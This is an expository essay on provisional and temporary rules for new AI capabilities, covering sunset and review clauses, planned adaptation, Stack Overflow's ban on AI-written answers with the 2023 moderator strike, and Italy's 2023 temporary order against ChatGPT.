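# Provisional rules for AI capabilities whose effects are not yet understood

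## What provisional rules are and why they are used

A provisional rule is one that its makers adopt on incomplete evidence and present as open to change or removal. Since 2022, websites, regulators and AI laboratories have written such rules for artificial intelligence, because new AI capabilities often reach the public before anyone knows what effects they will have. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described the same problem for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

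Early in a technology's life, a government can easily change how it develops but does not know which effects to guard against. By the time the effects are clear, firms, jobs and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes Collingridge: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." One of his examples was the car, whose makers could easily have altered the design in 1908, when nobody could predict the air pollution that cars would later cause.

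People have managed to control some technologies, although the dilemma, read literally, implies that this is impossible. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on environmental and safety regulation, explains some of these successes. Many new technologies do harm through mechanisms that are already understood, so regulators need not wait for experience. For example, chemists already understand the exhaust from a new engine. In aviation and nuclear power, competent organisations run standardised or closely watched equipment, and engineers can build in several layers of backup. According to the article, control is harder where the mechanism of harm is new, where the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or where the technology is a diffuse and loosely defined capability. General-purpose AI arguably has all three features, so it is a hard case even on this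 more hopeful account.

Collingridge's remedy was to prefer reversible decisions. In practice, according to Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, this meant keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that tolerate mistakes, and keeping down the "control cost", or the difficulty of correcting a mistaken decision. Collingridge applied this mainly to choices between technologies, such as many small power plants over a few large ones. People who write provisional rules apply the same idea to the rules themselves. They expect to get something wrong and try to make mistakes easy to correct.

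Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), argue that waiting to regulate is also a decision, because the technology keeps shaping society in the meantime. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, add that the case for acting can weaken as knowledge improves. Border closures, for example, work best against a pandemic before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. The legal scholars Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, argue instead that hasty laws are more likely to do damage than late ones, and that their errors become entrenched. The central question is whether a bad rule or a technology already in wide use is harder to undo. But Dickinson and Frazier also want any AI statute that passes to be narrow and temporary, so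 the two sides disagree more about how many early rules there should be than about their form.

### The instruments

Lawmakers, companies and regulators use several instruments to make a rule provisional. These instruments differ most in their default at expiry, which is what happens if nobody decides anything.

| Instrument | What it is | Default if nobody decides |
|---|---|---|
| Interim measure | A rule in force until a fuller one replaces it, with or without an end date | It continues, unless it has an end date |
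| Sunset clause | A provision that ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it | The law ends |
| Review clause | A duty to re-examine a rule by a set date | The rule continues, whatever the review finds |
| Pilot | Permission to use a capability on a limited scale, under supervision, in order to learn from it | The permission runs out and the ordinary rules return |
| Moratorium | A temporary halt to an activity | The activity resumes on the end date; without one, the halt continues |
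| Delayed start date, or sunrise clause | A provision that brings a law into force later, on a date or once a condition holds | With a date, the law starts; with a condition, it waits |

A halt that an organisation imposes on itself is a "pause".

*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) points out that a legislature can always extend a temporary law or repeal a permanent one, so on paper the two differ only in what happens without a vote. That default matters because passing a bill takes far more effort than blocking one, which gives a large advantage to whichever outcome needs no bill. *Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses* (Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues, 2005) studies the two kinds of clause together as related tools, but if a legislature is deadlocked, a sunset clause ends the law and a review clause leaves it in place.

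In a study for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) note that expiry under a sunset clause may be automatic or may depend on a positive or negative vote of the legislature. If a law continues unless the legislature votes it down, it has a sunset clause in little more than name. A rule can also end when a condition is met instead of on a set date. In *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses*, Gangur (2025) separates clauses tied to a date from clauses tied to a condition, and sorts the conditional ones by how much legal certainty they leave. An exit condition is any stated fact or requirement that ends or loosens a rule once met. A date such as "until 1 May" is easy to plan around. A condition such as "until a reliable test exists" is closer to the reason for the rule, but somebody has to judge whether the test is reliable.

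Pilots are often called regulatory sandboxes, which Ranchordás (2021), in *Experimental lawmaking in the EU*, defines as experimental regimes that temporarily waive or modify legal requirements or offer tailored guidance. A sunrise clause addresses the problem of a regulator that is not ready to enforce a law. Dickinson and Frazier would delay the law until the agency has the staff, measurements and independent testing to enforce it. They regard sunrise and sunset clauses as complements, with the sunrise clause controlling when enforcement begins and the sunset clause controlling whether it continues.

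### Four design questions and two failures

Platforms, legislatures and laboratories describe their provisional rules in different terms. Four questions make the rules comparable:

1. What triggers the rule?
2. What evidence does anyone gather while it runs?
3. Who may change it?
4. What happens if nobody acts?

A rule's trigger determines whether it continues to cover the cases it was meant for. Dickinson and Frazier criticise two state bills, California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, for tying some duties to the computing power used to train a model. The drafters meant to cover only the largest models, but as computing power grows, more models cross a fixed threshold and the rule comes to cover ordinary ones. Computing power may also be a poor measure of the harm that worried the drafters.

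Kolt and colleagues compared four prominent AI governance frameworks from the United States, China and the European Union. All four allow for revision, but none specifies what information would trigger it. They do not always consider this a defect, since rules that try to anticipate every contingency tend to fail. But if a rule has no exit condition, a company or researcher who wants it changed cannot tell which findings would count.

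An agency can amend its own order faster than a parliament can amend a statute, but it may be less candid about the order's faults because it is judging its own past decision. Genus and Stirling raise the separate question of who gets heard, and criticise Collingridge for never saying how to identify the people a technology affects or how to give them real influence over the decision.

According to *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, whether a temporary policy is renewed depends less on the policy itself than on the permanent policy that would apply if it expired, and on whether certain key legislators can accept that permanent policy. A legislator may therefore renew a law that has performed badly because the alternative is worse, so renewal alone is weak evidence that a provisional rule worked.

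Provisional rules typically fail in two ways. A sticky rule stays in force without anyone re-examining the reasons for it. Dickinson and Frazier describe how statutes become sticky as firms rearrange their business around the new law and compliance work creates groups with a stake in keeping it. Like the technology in Collingridge's dilemma, the rule becomes harder to change as it becomes established. An ignored rule is one that the people or firms it covers do not follow, or that nobody enforces. If a legislature demands audits but does not fund staff who can read them, paperwork accumulates without improving oversight. The two failures can occur together, as when nobody obeys a rule or repeals it.

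### The theory behind temporary rules

Gersen, then at the University of Chicago Law School, offered the main theoretical case for temporary laws, which is that they can reduce error. A legislature that decides now and again when the law expires has at least as much information the second time. If the right policy depends on facts, a legislature that decides in stages is more likely to find it. Venture capitalists work in a similar way when they fund a young company in instalments and keep the option to stop. The benefit depends on how uncertain the first decision is. If lawmakers were probably right at the start, they learn little from a second vote, which takes effort and gives opponents another chance to defeat the law.

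Temporary laws may also limit the damage from alarm. People tend to overestimate risks that come easily to mind, such as a recent disaster, and politicians can rarely resist demands to act. Gersen argues that they shouldn't always resist, because the public may have underestimated the same risk before the disaster. A temporary law lets them act at once and postpones the long-term commitment until the fear has had time to fade. Temporary laws may also give companies a reason to be honest. Companies often know more about their products than legislators do, but legislators can punish them at renewal for having misled the first time. Gersen concludes that for newly recognised risks the presumption should favour temporary laws.

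Gersen then tested the theory on the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which promised insurers three years of federal help with losses from terrorism. The results were mixed. Congress weighed several bills before extending the programme in 2005 with a higher threshold for payment and a new end date, rather than renewing it automatically. But the prospect of renewal had not made the insurance industry candid. Insurers described terrorism as uniquely unpredictable, unlike earthquakes and hurricanes, although they had earlier campaigned for similar federal help with natural disasters. The hearings gave those campaigns little weight. Gersen calls this something of an embarrassment for the argument about honesty.

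Using a temporary rule as an experiment can be misleading because people behave differently when they know the rule will end. They rush to collect a benefit before it expires and put off expensive changes if they expect a requirement to lapse. Lawmakers may then extend a measure that only looked effective or drop one that would have worked. Gersen infers that temporary laws are most useful for learning when the evidence comes from outside the rule, such as from ongoing scientific research. For AI, this favours rules that allow time to test a model's abilities over rules meant to show how companies adapt to regulation.

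Sofia Ranchordás, a legal scholar, groups sunset clauses with experimental legislation because both fix in advance when a rule ends. In an article on platforms such as Uber and Airbnb, she supports experiments in some cases, but in others would delay any regulation, temporary or permanent, until more information exists or the product is in wide commercial use. If a coming technology might be dangerous, a sunrise clause can state the safety requirements beforehand. In *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*, Ranchordás (2021) argues that poor design limits the internal validity of many legal experiments, meaning how far anyone can attribute the results to the rule. For example, if complaints fall during a pilot that has no comparison group, it is unclear whether the new rules caused the fall.

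A sunset clause forces a second decision but does not provide new evidence for it. Planned adaptation, an idea from research on risk regulation, adds that evidence. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) reserves the term for programmes that commit in advance to re-evaluating a policy from scratch and systematically collect new evidence for that re-evaluation. McCray and colleagues assembled 32 US federal initiatives that reportedly revisited existing rules, most of them in health, safety and the environment, and found that five qualified. Six of the others promised reviews every two, three or five years, but the researchers could not confirm that an agency had carried out any of these reviews. Some programmes showed "changing without learning", in which officials altered rules without trying to find out what the rules had done. Others showed "learning without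 changing". For example, the federal highway safety agency published a series of studies on the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used one to adjust a rule.

The US system of air quality standards is the most developed of the five. Congress required a new scientific review of each standard every five years. Outside specialists check the Environmental Protection Agency's summary of the evidence before the agency's policy officials consider a change. A ten-year research programme studied particulate matter, the fine particles in smoke and dust, specifically to inform the coming reviews. The agency first measured all suspended particles, then those under 10 micrometres and later those under 2.5, because new studies linked the smaller particles most strongly to ill health. Even in this system, the agency missed its five-year deadlines and began several reviews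 only after lawsuits and court orders.

All five programmes keep the people who assess the evidence apart from the people who change the rule. McCray and colleagues found that the pressure for this came from outside the agencies, often from Congress. Agencies have reasons to resist. Revising a rule can look like weakness, money for re-examining old decisions is scarce, and a requirement that may soon be loosened is harder to enforce. McCray and colleagues also suspect that many firms prefer a poor rule to a changing one. But they argue that few people will pay for research on a question that everyone regards as settled by a permanent rule, whereas a scheduled review gives researchers and their funders a date to work towards. A 2016 conference, described in IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018), extended the approach to autonomous cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine.

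Duties to review rules produce very uneven results. Frazier reports in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* that nine US agencies analysed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few. A later study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies found that the agencies revised, clarified or removed text 90 percent of the time. Some of those revisions may have been minor, but the wide gap suggests that a review clause achieves about as much as the people in charge of the review want it to.

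### Objections

An old complaint about temporary law is that it leaves people unsure what the law will be. Frazier supports sunset clauses but concedes that a vague one leaves companies unsure how far to adjust their operations to a rule that may soon expire. Ranchordás (2015), in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations*, answers that some temporary uncertainty may be needed for laws to keep matching the society they govern, and that this gives more certainty in the long run. This argument applies better to a sunset clause with a known date and known criteria than to an interim measure with neither.

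Another complaint is that every renewal invites a new round of lobbying. James Madison raised a version of it in 1790, against Thomas Jefferson's proposal that all laws and constitutions should expire after 19 years. Gersen replies with an economic argument. Suppose a law is worth *v* to an interest group in each period, and the group values each later period at a fraction δ of the one before. A law certain to last forever is then worth *v*/(1 − δ), or 10*v* if δ is 0.9, while a law lasting three periods is worth only 2.71*v*. A group should therefore spend less on lobbying for the temporary law. But cheaper laws also attract smaller groups that could not afford to pursue a permanent one, and legislators may earn more from a series of short deals than from a single long one. Total lobbying could therefore rise or fall, and Gersen admits that these estimates are speculative.

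In *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar (2011) rejects the main argument for sunset provisions, denying that they tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Some of Gersen's own evidence supports this view. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring certain workers, and later made it permanent, despite extensive evidence that the credit had little or no influence on employers. Many state sunset laws of the 1970s also disappointed their supporters. But Congress has let some temporary provisions lapse and thoroughly rewritten others. The informational case for temporary rules therefore depends on someone gathering evidence and someone else having to respond to it, and an expiration date in the statute does not guarantee either.

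### A worked example

A calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on the review. Suppose a new AI capability brings benefits worth 40 in each of two periods but has a 30% chance of being dangerous, in which case general use causes a single irreversible loss of 200. Allowing general use now has an expected value of 80 − 0.3 × 200 = 20.

The alternative is to ban the capability for one period, study it and then decide. This example assumes that the study reveals for certain whether the capability is dangerous. The first period yields nothing. With probability 0.7, the study clears the capability and the second period yields 40; otherwise the ban stays. The expected value is 0.7 × 40 = 28, so the ban is better than immediate permission even though it gives up half of the possible benefit. With these payoffs, that is true whenever the chance of danger is above 25%.

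If the review takes place only with probability *r*, and the ban continues without it, the ban is worth 28*r*, which exceeds 20 only if *r* is above about 0.71. With a two-in-three chance of review, allowing the capability at once and accepting the risk would be better. A sunset clause does not solve this problem by itself. If the ban lapses without a review, the capability goes into general use untested for one period, which is worth 40 − 60 = −20, and *r* then has to exceed about 0.83. Neither default is safer in general, because with a possible loss of 100 instead of 200, a period of untested use would be worth 40 − 30 = 10, and automatic expiry would be the better default.

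So far the example has assumed that researchers can learn what they need without releasing the capability. If they can learn only from its use, a ban produces no new information. At the end of the first period the regulator faces the same odds with less to gain, so it keeps the ban and ends up with 0. A pilot on 10% of users yields 26 if benefit and harm both shrink in proportion. The first period is worth 4 − 6 = −2, and a review that opens the capability to everyone only if it proves safe adds 28. The pilot's value depends on the review too. If permission simply expires when no review takes place, *r* must exceed about 0.79 for the pilot to beat immediate permission. The result also assumes that harm scales with the number of users. If a single user could cause the whole loss, limiting the pilot to a tenth of users might do little to reduce the danger.

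## Stack Overflow's temporary ban on AI-written answers

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers ask questions and other users answer them for free. Readers vote on the answers, and votes earn the author reputation points, which unlock powers such as editing other people's posts. Elected volunteer moderators handle the harder cases. The company behind the site, Stack Exchange, runs more than 170 such sites on different subjects, and each site makes many of its own rules.

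OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within days, Stack Overflow users were pasting questions into it and posting the output as answers, and on 5 December the moderators banned the practice. Stack Overflow's *Policy*, as it stood on 29 July 2026, still gives their reasons. ChatGPT's answers were often wrong but usually looked plausible, and users could produce them with almost no effort. Users posted thousands of them, and often only someone who knew the subject well and read closely could tell that an answer was bad, so the volunteers who check posts could not keep up.

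The moderators called the ban temporary because only some of them were on the site that weekend, and they felt they had no right to impose a permanent rule that way. But they thought they had a duty to keep the site working while users discussed the matter and the company considered a policy for all its sites. They consulted the company before acting. ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform* reported at the time that a final policy would follow discussion with staff and users. The moderators were waiting for a consensus and a company decision, and they set no end date or level of accuracy at which they would reconsider.

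The ban covers questions as well as answers, and it forbids using AI to reword an answer that the user wrote. Moderators may punish a user for posting AI text even if the post is otherwise acceptable. They wanted to deal with users instead of individual posts because they could not manage to check each post. The company let them suspend users for 30 days on a first offence, also as a temporary measure.

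As a narrower remedy, some users proposed limiting how quickly anyone could post answers, with or without AI. One suggested a wait of at least an hour between answers for people with little reputation. Others objected that waiting does not make anyone check an answer and that the limit would punish honest users. Within days the company adopted a milder version, raising the wait for newcomers from 3 to 30 minutes.

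The company then let each site decide whether to ban AI-written answers. Where a site permits AI text, users must still credit it, because the company does not count it as their own work. Server Fault, a sister site for system administrators, took this option.

### The company restricts enforcement

On 29 May 2023 the company sent moderators a private instruction that made the ban almost unenforceable. Stack Exchange (2023) published the text two months later. The company told moderators to stop relying on AI detectors, which are programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text, and to generally stop suspending people for AI content. Moderators could accept only an author's voluntary admission as evidence, though obvious leftovers, such as a mention of ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff, counted as an admission. They could still act against a flood of poor answers, but only on the grounds of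 quality. The company also withdrew the 30-day suspensions.

The company had tested detectors on posts written before ChatGPT existed, so every positive result was a mistake. The detectors wrongly flagged 32% of these posts, give or take 6 points. Flagging a post only when several detectors agreed cut the rate to about 12%. The company also cited research in which detectors wrongly flagged 45% to 80% of texts by non-native English speakers. On its own sites, users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for AI use as their share of activity would predict, while users in the United States received 0.6 times as many.

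The share of flagged posts that are human depends both on how often a detector wrongly flags human posts and on how common AI posts are. The company later estimated that about 2.5% of Stack Overflow answers in early 2023 came from AI. At that rate, 1,000 answers would include 25 from AI. A detector that caught all 25 and wrongly flagged 32% of the other 975 would flag 312 human answers, so about 93% of the flagged answers would be human. With the 12% error rate, the share would still be about 82%, so detectors of that quality were useless for screening a whole site.

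IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* reported that moderators insisted detectors had never played a large role in their decisions. A detector's verdict is much more likely to be right if a post already looks suspicious for other reasons. But the company had also ruled out those other reasons, including writing style and the timing of answers. It argued that moderators had trained their instincts on the output of bad detectors.

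In June the company released more of its evidence in *GPT on the platform*, by Philippe Beaudette, its vice-president of community. *GPT on the platform* looked at people who posted three or more answers in a week. Before the ban, moderators suspended about 0.4% of them within three weeks. Afterwards they suspended 6.6%. Beaudette compared this with an estimate of how many AI answers users were posting, based on the drafts the site saves while people type. A pasted answer usually leaves few drafts. By this measure, AI answers had fallen from about 700 a week in early 2023 to between 70 and 100, but there should have been at least 330 a week if all the suspensions were correct. Beaudette inferred that moderators were suspending many innocent people.

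The argument depends heavily on an indirect measure. Somebody who pastes an AI answer and then edits it leaves more drafts, so the count of AI answers could fall as users learned to hide their AI use. The ban may also have caused some of the fall. The Stack Overflow user kaya3 asked why the analysis used one week of answers but three weeks for suspensions, and whether other choices would give the same result. kaya3 added that even 70 AI answers a week would accumulate and still need removing. Another user pointed out that the differences between countries might partly reflect how much people there used ChatGPT.

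The company conceded that it could not list the moderators' mistakes, because it had no reliable way to identify AI text either. The instruction restricted moderators' use of both detectors and their own judgement. The company's tests were strong evidence against the detectors, but its case against the moderators' judgement was much weaker.

### The strike and the settlement

The company publicly posted a shorter, milder version of the instruction on 30 May, but did not allow moderators to reveal the private one. On 5 June a group of moderators and users went on strike. In an open letter quoted in Gizmodo's *Stack Overflow Moderators Stop Work in Protest of Lax AI-Generated Content Guidelines*, they called the new rule "a near-total prohibition on moderating AI-generated content". The company told Gizmodo that 11% of moderators had stopped work, and later told IT Brew that 22% had. By 9 June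 more than 1,100 people had signed the letter, including over 100 of the network's 538 moderators. Volunteers also switched off a program that detects spam, and spam often stayed up for half an hour or more.

The strike was about more than AI. Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2025), in *AI Didn't Start the Fire*, analysed 2,070 messages from the network's discussion site and interviewed 14 current and former users, moderators and employees. They traced the conflict to years of the company increasingly making decisions alone, and to a 2019 dispute over a moderator, which had badly damaged trust. Two days into the strike, the chief executive's push to stop publishing free copies of the sites' content added another grievance. The size of the strike is therefore a poor guide to how many people objected to the AI instruction itself.

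Three negotiators from each side met on a private chat server for several weeks and announced an agreement on 2 August. Stack Exchange withdrew its instruction and replaced it with an "interim policy". Moderators could again act on a post if it showed one strong sign of AI authorship or several weak ones, but they had to be able to name those signs if the company asked. At the moderators' request, the list of signs stayed secret so that users could not learn to avoid them. The interim policy was to last until a working group of moderators, staff and other users recommended a permanent one, but the company set no deadline for the group.

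The agreement also required the company to give moderators at least seven business days to comment on any binding policy for the whole network, and barred it from using a secret policy to order them to act against users or ignore reports. The strikers called off the strike on 7 August, after votes of 50 to 0 among moderators and 130 to 7 among other participants. For about ten weeks, Stack Overflow's moderators had wanted to enforce the ban but hardly could, so it was close to an ignored rule.

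The settlement produced a way to gather evidence about whether AI had written an answer. The working group and the company's data staff tested the accuracy of each proposed sign of AI authorship over several rounds, and a company employee had to approve the sign before moderators could use it. The company also began testing how well moderators could recognise AI text. None of this work measured how often AI answers were correct, which was the moderators' original reason for the ban.

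### How the temporary ban became permanent

During the strike, the announcement was still titled "Temporary policy: ChatGPT is banned". *Why wasn't the new policy about AI generated content made more visible*, a user's question from that time, noted that the title was still displayed even though the company had probably overridden the policy. By July 2026 the title was "Policy: Generative AI (e.g., ChatGPT) is banned". A section on the ban's history explains the change: votes on the post show what the moderators call "an overwhelming consensus", and the company has left the decision to each site.

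The moderators kept their promise as they had defined it. They had asked for time to find out whether the community and the company would accept the ban, and both did. But once their authority to impose the ban was settled, nobody was required to check again how accurate AI-written answers were.

According to the policy, the ban is necessary because the average rate of correct answers from ChatGPT and other generative AI "is too low". The moderators wrote that about the ChatGPT of December 2022, and AI models have since become far better at programming. Yet the claim is still in the present tense and covers all generative AI, and a footnote still introduces ChatGPT as a chatbot announced on 30 November 2022. The policy cites no measurement of accuracy from 2022 or later, and no comparable figure for human answers.

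*ChatGPT vs LLaMA* (Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh, 2024) examined how reliably ChatGPT and LLaMA, a model Meta released in early 2023, answered questions from Stack Overflow. A journal version, *LLMs and Stack Overflow discussions*, was published in 2025. But a study of models from that period is of little use for judging the models of late 2026. A useful test would collect answers to recent questions from both current models and users, and have experts grade them without knowing which were which. Moderators would also have to decide beforehand what result would change their minds, which the policy has never specified.

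Without such a test, the ban is a sticky rule, though an unusual one. Users have argued about it at length, and moderators deleted more than 300 comments from the announcement alone before locking it. They have reopened the questions of who may enforce the ban and how, but the claim about accuracy has not changed.

### The company's own AI answers

In 2025 the company began publishing AI answers itself. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* described an experiment called Answer Assistant on three of the network's smaller sites, for arts and crafts, the Raspberry Pi computer and user-experience design. Moderators on each site had agreed to take part. An AI model drafted an answer, which stayed hidden until users with at least 50 reputation points had checked and edited it. The site then published it under a bot's name. The company hoped to reduce the number of unanswered questions,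 but most early responses from users were hostile.

This pilot was a good way to test the accuracy claim, because reviewers' decisions would show how many AI drafts were good enough to publish and how much editing they needed. The three sites did not include Stack Overflow, which received about 1,200 questions a day when the next-largest site received 155.

Stack Overflow introduced a chat tool called AI Assist in July 2025 and had put it on the home page by December. The tool first looks for existing answers by users, then has a language model fill any gaps. That December, a user asked staff how they could reconcile the tool with a ban based on the unreliability of language models. Other users replied, correctly, that the ban had only ever covered what people post. A bad reply in a chat window also doesn't join the public archive or add to the volunteers' work. But the company now offers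 readers AI text on the same site where its policy bans users from posting such text as too unreliable. If the company has measured how often AI Assist is right, the moderators could use the result.

### Studies of the bans

Researchers have estimated the effects of the bans using difference-in-differences, in which they take the change at a site with a ban and subtract the change over the same period at a site without one. If the average answer grew by 20 words at the site with the ban and by 5 at the other, the estimated effect is 15 words. The estimate is valid only if both sites would have changed by the same amount without the ban.

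In *Unraveling the Impact*, Borwankar, Khern-am-nuai and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with AskProgramming, a Reddit forum. After the ban, Stack Overflow's answers became longer, more complex in their language and more positive in tone than the forum's, and they received more upvotes. The study found no clear change in how people wrote questions, but users posted fewer questions and answers, and fewer people contributed for the first time. The team also checked the results using Italy's temporary order against ChatGPT, and ran an experiment in which 440 people considered how a ban would change their answers. The researchers' explanation is that people try harder to show their knowledge when a site restricts AI text.

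The ban's effect on posting is hard to isolate, mainly because ChatGPT was released only five days earlier. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) found that the release reduced activity on Stack Overflow but not in Reddit's programming forums, so much of the fall in posts could be due to ChatGPT itself. The longer wait between newcomers' answers, which began in the same week as the ban, may also have reduced contributions.

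ChatGPT could also explain the longer answers. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) analysed two years of posts and attributed longer questions and answers, longer code and harder questions to ChatGPT's arrival. If people take their easy questions to a chatbot, the remaining questions need longer answers with or without a ban. The Italian check helps because Italy's order came months after ChatGPT's release, but that order blocked access to ChatGPT, whereas Stack Overflow only forbade users to post its output. The experiment avoids the timing problem, although people may not behave as they predict.

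*The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a better comparison group, comparing sites across the whole Stack Exchange network that banned AI text with those that did not. ChatGPT became available to all the sites on the same day, so its general effect should largely cancel out. The bans increased the number of questions but lowered the share that received a satisfactory answer within the expected time. Questions increased in topics where AI is less reliable and where people expect social contact. Answers slowed in topics where AI does well and social contact matters little.

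Both effects appeared only on sites outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics. This suggests that on a programming site like Stack Overflow, the ban neither attracted questions nor slowed good answers by much. It also makes it more likely that ChatGPT, not the ban, caused the drop in questions that Borwankar and colleagues measured. The comparison still has a weakness, because each site chose whether to adopt a ban. If the sites with the most AI answers were the most likely to adopt one, their activity may already have been changing differently from activity on other sites.

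Neither Borwankar and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues measured whether answers were correct. Upvotes are the closest substitute, but the moderators had banned ChatGPT because its wrong answers looked right, and readers can upvote such answers. Enforcement also varied, so any data from the summer of 2023 would include weeks when sites had a ban but moderators could rarely apply it.

### The case for keeping the ban

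The ban has very strong support among the users who vote on site policy. Its announcement has a score of 5,483 (votes in favour minus votes against) on Stack Overflow's discussion site. The voters are not a random sample of the site's readers, and many voted when ChatGPT was new. But they include many of the volunteers who write and check answers, and the site depends on their continuing to do so.

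Some of the reasons for the ban would still apply even if AI answers were usually correct. According to the site's help page, as DevClass summarised it, people who ask a question expect a human to have written the answer, and AI tools cannot cite their sources reliably. People can also easily get an AI answer elsewhere, so they gain little from finding one on Stack Overflow, and this reason becomes stronger as chatbots improve.

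Answers also still take less effort to generate than to check, which one user described as a few seconds compared with the minutes a reader needs to understand and test an answer. A lower error rate would mean fewer bad answers, but each one could be harder to spot because reviewers would see fewer obvious mistakes. Another user feared that the site's volunteers would end up checking the output of AI companies' models for free. AI companies also train models on Stack Overflow's archive, and DevClass cited Rice University research that found models lose quality or variety if they train on AI output without enough fresh human data.

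Despite these arguments, the ban still excludes correct answers that an expert has checked and prevents people who struggle with written English from using AI to improve their wording. Requiring users to credit AI text, as Server Fault does, would avoid both problems, but it would give volunteers more to check and depend on users being honest about their sources.

The evidence that people want human answers is also weaker for programming than for other subjects. Ma and colleagues found that bans attracted questions in topics where people expect social contact, but saw no such effect on technical sites. Stack Overflow's moderators could ask the people who post questions whether they would accept a correct answer from a machine.

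## Italy's temporary order against ChatGPT

Four months after Stack Overflow's ban, which covered only posts on its own site, Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT itself. On 30 March 2023 the authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country the next day. The service returned on 28 April, after OpenAI reported that it had met a published list of conditions.

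### The emergency order

The case began with a software fault. On 20 March ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. The fault may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers, including 440 people in Italy. The authority learned of it from the press and opened an inquiry. As Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) recounts, the inquiry soon went beyond the fault to four broader objections under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law:

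- OpenAI had not properly told people that it was collecting their data.
- It had no evident legal basis for training its models on that data.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms required them to be at least 13.

Article 58 of the GDPR allows a national authority to impose a temporary or permanent limit on data processing, including a ban. The Italian authority's four-member board normally makes such decisions, but its president, Pasquale Stanzione, used his power to act alone in an emergency. An order of this kind lapses unless the full board confirms it within a month (Il Foglio, 2023). The board confirmed Stanzione's order on 8 April, after which it had no end date and would have continued if nobody acted.

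The first announcement was vague about how the order could end. AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reported that it would last until ChatGPT complied with privacy law. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done to comply. The authority had not explicitly told OpenAI to block Italian users, but the company could not serve them without processing their data.

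### The nine conditions

On 3 April OpenAI offered to meet the authority, and its executives spoke to the board by video two days later. In letters on 6 and 7 April the company promised to cooperate and asked the authority to lift the order. The authority replied with nine measures, which Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) sets out in full. The authority would suspend the order once OpenAI had carried out the first seven, which were due by 30 April; the other two were due later.

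| Condition | Deadline | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish a notice explaining how it uses people's data for training and what rights they have | 30 April | Published a privacy policy and help pages |
| 2. Let people in Italy, including non-users, object to the use of their data | 30 April | Added an online form for users across Europe |
| 3. Let people correct false information about themselves, or delete it if correction is technically impossible | 30 April | Accepted requests by form or email, but was still researching correction |
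| 4. Show users the notice before they register or return | 30 April | Added links to the home, log-in and registration pages |
| 5. Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data | 30 April | Chose "legitimate interest" instead |
| 6. Let users opt out of training on their own data | 30 April | Added an opt-out form |
| 7. Ask all users in Italy for their age and keep out minors | 30 April | Barred under-13s and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm a parent's consent |
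| 8. Submit a plan for verifying ages | 31 May, to start by 30 September | Sent a list of options in May and chose a provider in September |
| 9. Run an information campaign in the mass media, with content agreed with the authority | 15 May | Placed notices in two newspapers and gave an interview, without prior agreement |

Legitimate interest is a legal basis that lets a company use personal data without consent, as long as people's rights do not outweigh the company's reasons for using it. The authority had offered OpenAI a choice between legitimate interest and consent.

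OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and it restored ChatGPT in Italy the same day. It had met two of them only loosely. It could not promise to correct a false statement about a person, although the authority had already allowed deletion as a substitute. The age check relied entirely on what users typed, and it let in teenagers who said a parent had agreed. The authority still accepted the check, and later counted it in OpenAI's favour when setting a fine.

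Real age verification came later. In its May letter, OpenAI listed several possible methods, including Italy's public digital identity system, credit cards and estimates by AI, and noted that European regulators had no common position on age verification. The authority told OpenAI to choose a method itself. In September OpenAI chose Yoti, a company that checks ages without passing the underlying documents or photographs to its client. Users could show an identity document or let Yoti estimate their age from a selfie, with an error of 1.79 years, which is too imprecise to separate 12-year-olds from 13-year-olds reliably. After a short trial, OpenAI revised the methods and added a credit card check.

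The information campaign went worse. On 18 May the authority objected strongly that OpenAI had started it without agreeing the content with it first. OpenAI then offered television and radio messages, but in June the authority said the newspaper and television plans fell below expectations and were unlikely to reach the intended public. It also refused to let OpenAI use the authority's logo.

### Why the order ended within a month

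The authority had turned a general demand to obey privacy law into a short list of tasks. OpenAI could complete most of them within weeks, and anyone could check the results by opening its website. If the authority had kept the block in place until it decided whether ChatGPT complied with the GDPR, the block could have lasted more than a year, because that decision did not come until November 2024. On 4 April 2023, the authority sent OpenAI its first formal questions about how ChatGPT worked, and the company answered them on 19 May, three weeks after the service had returned.

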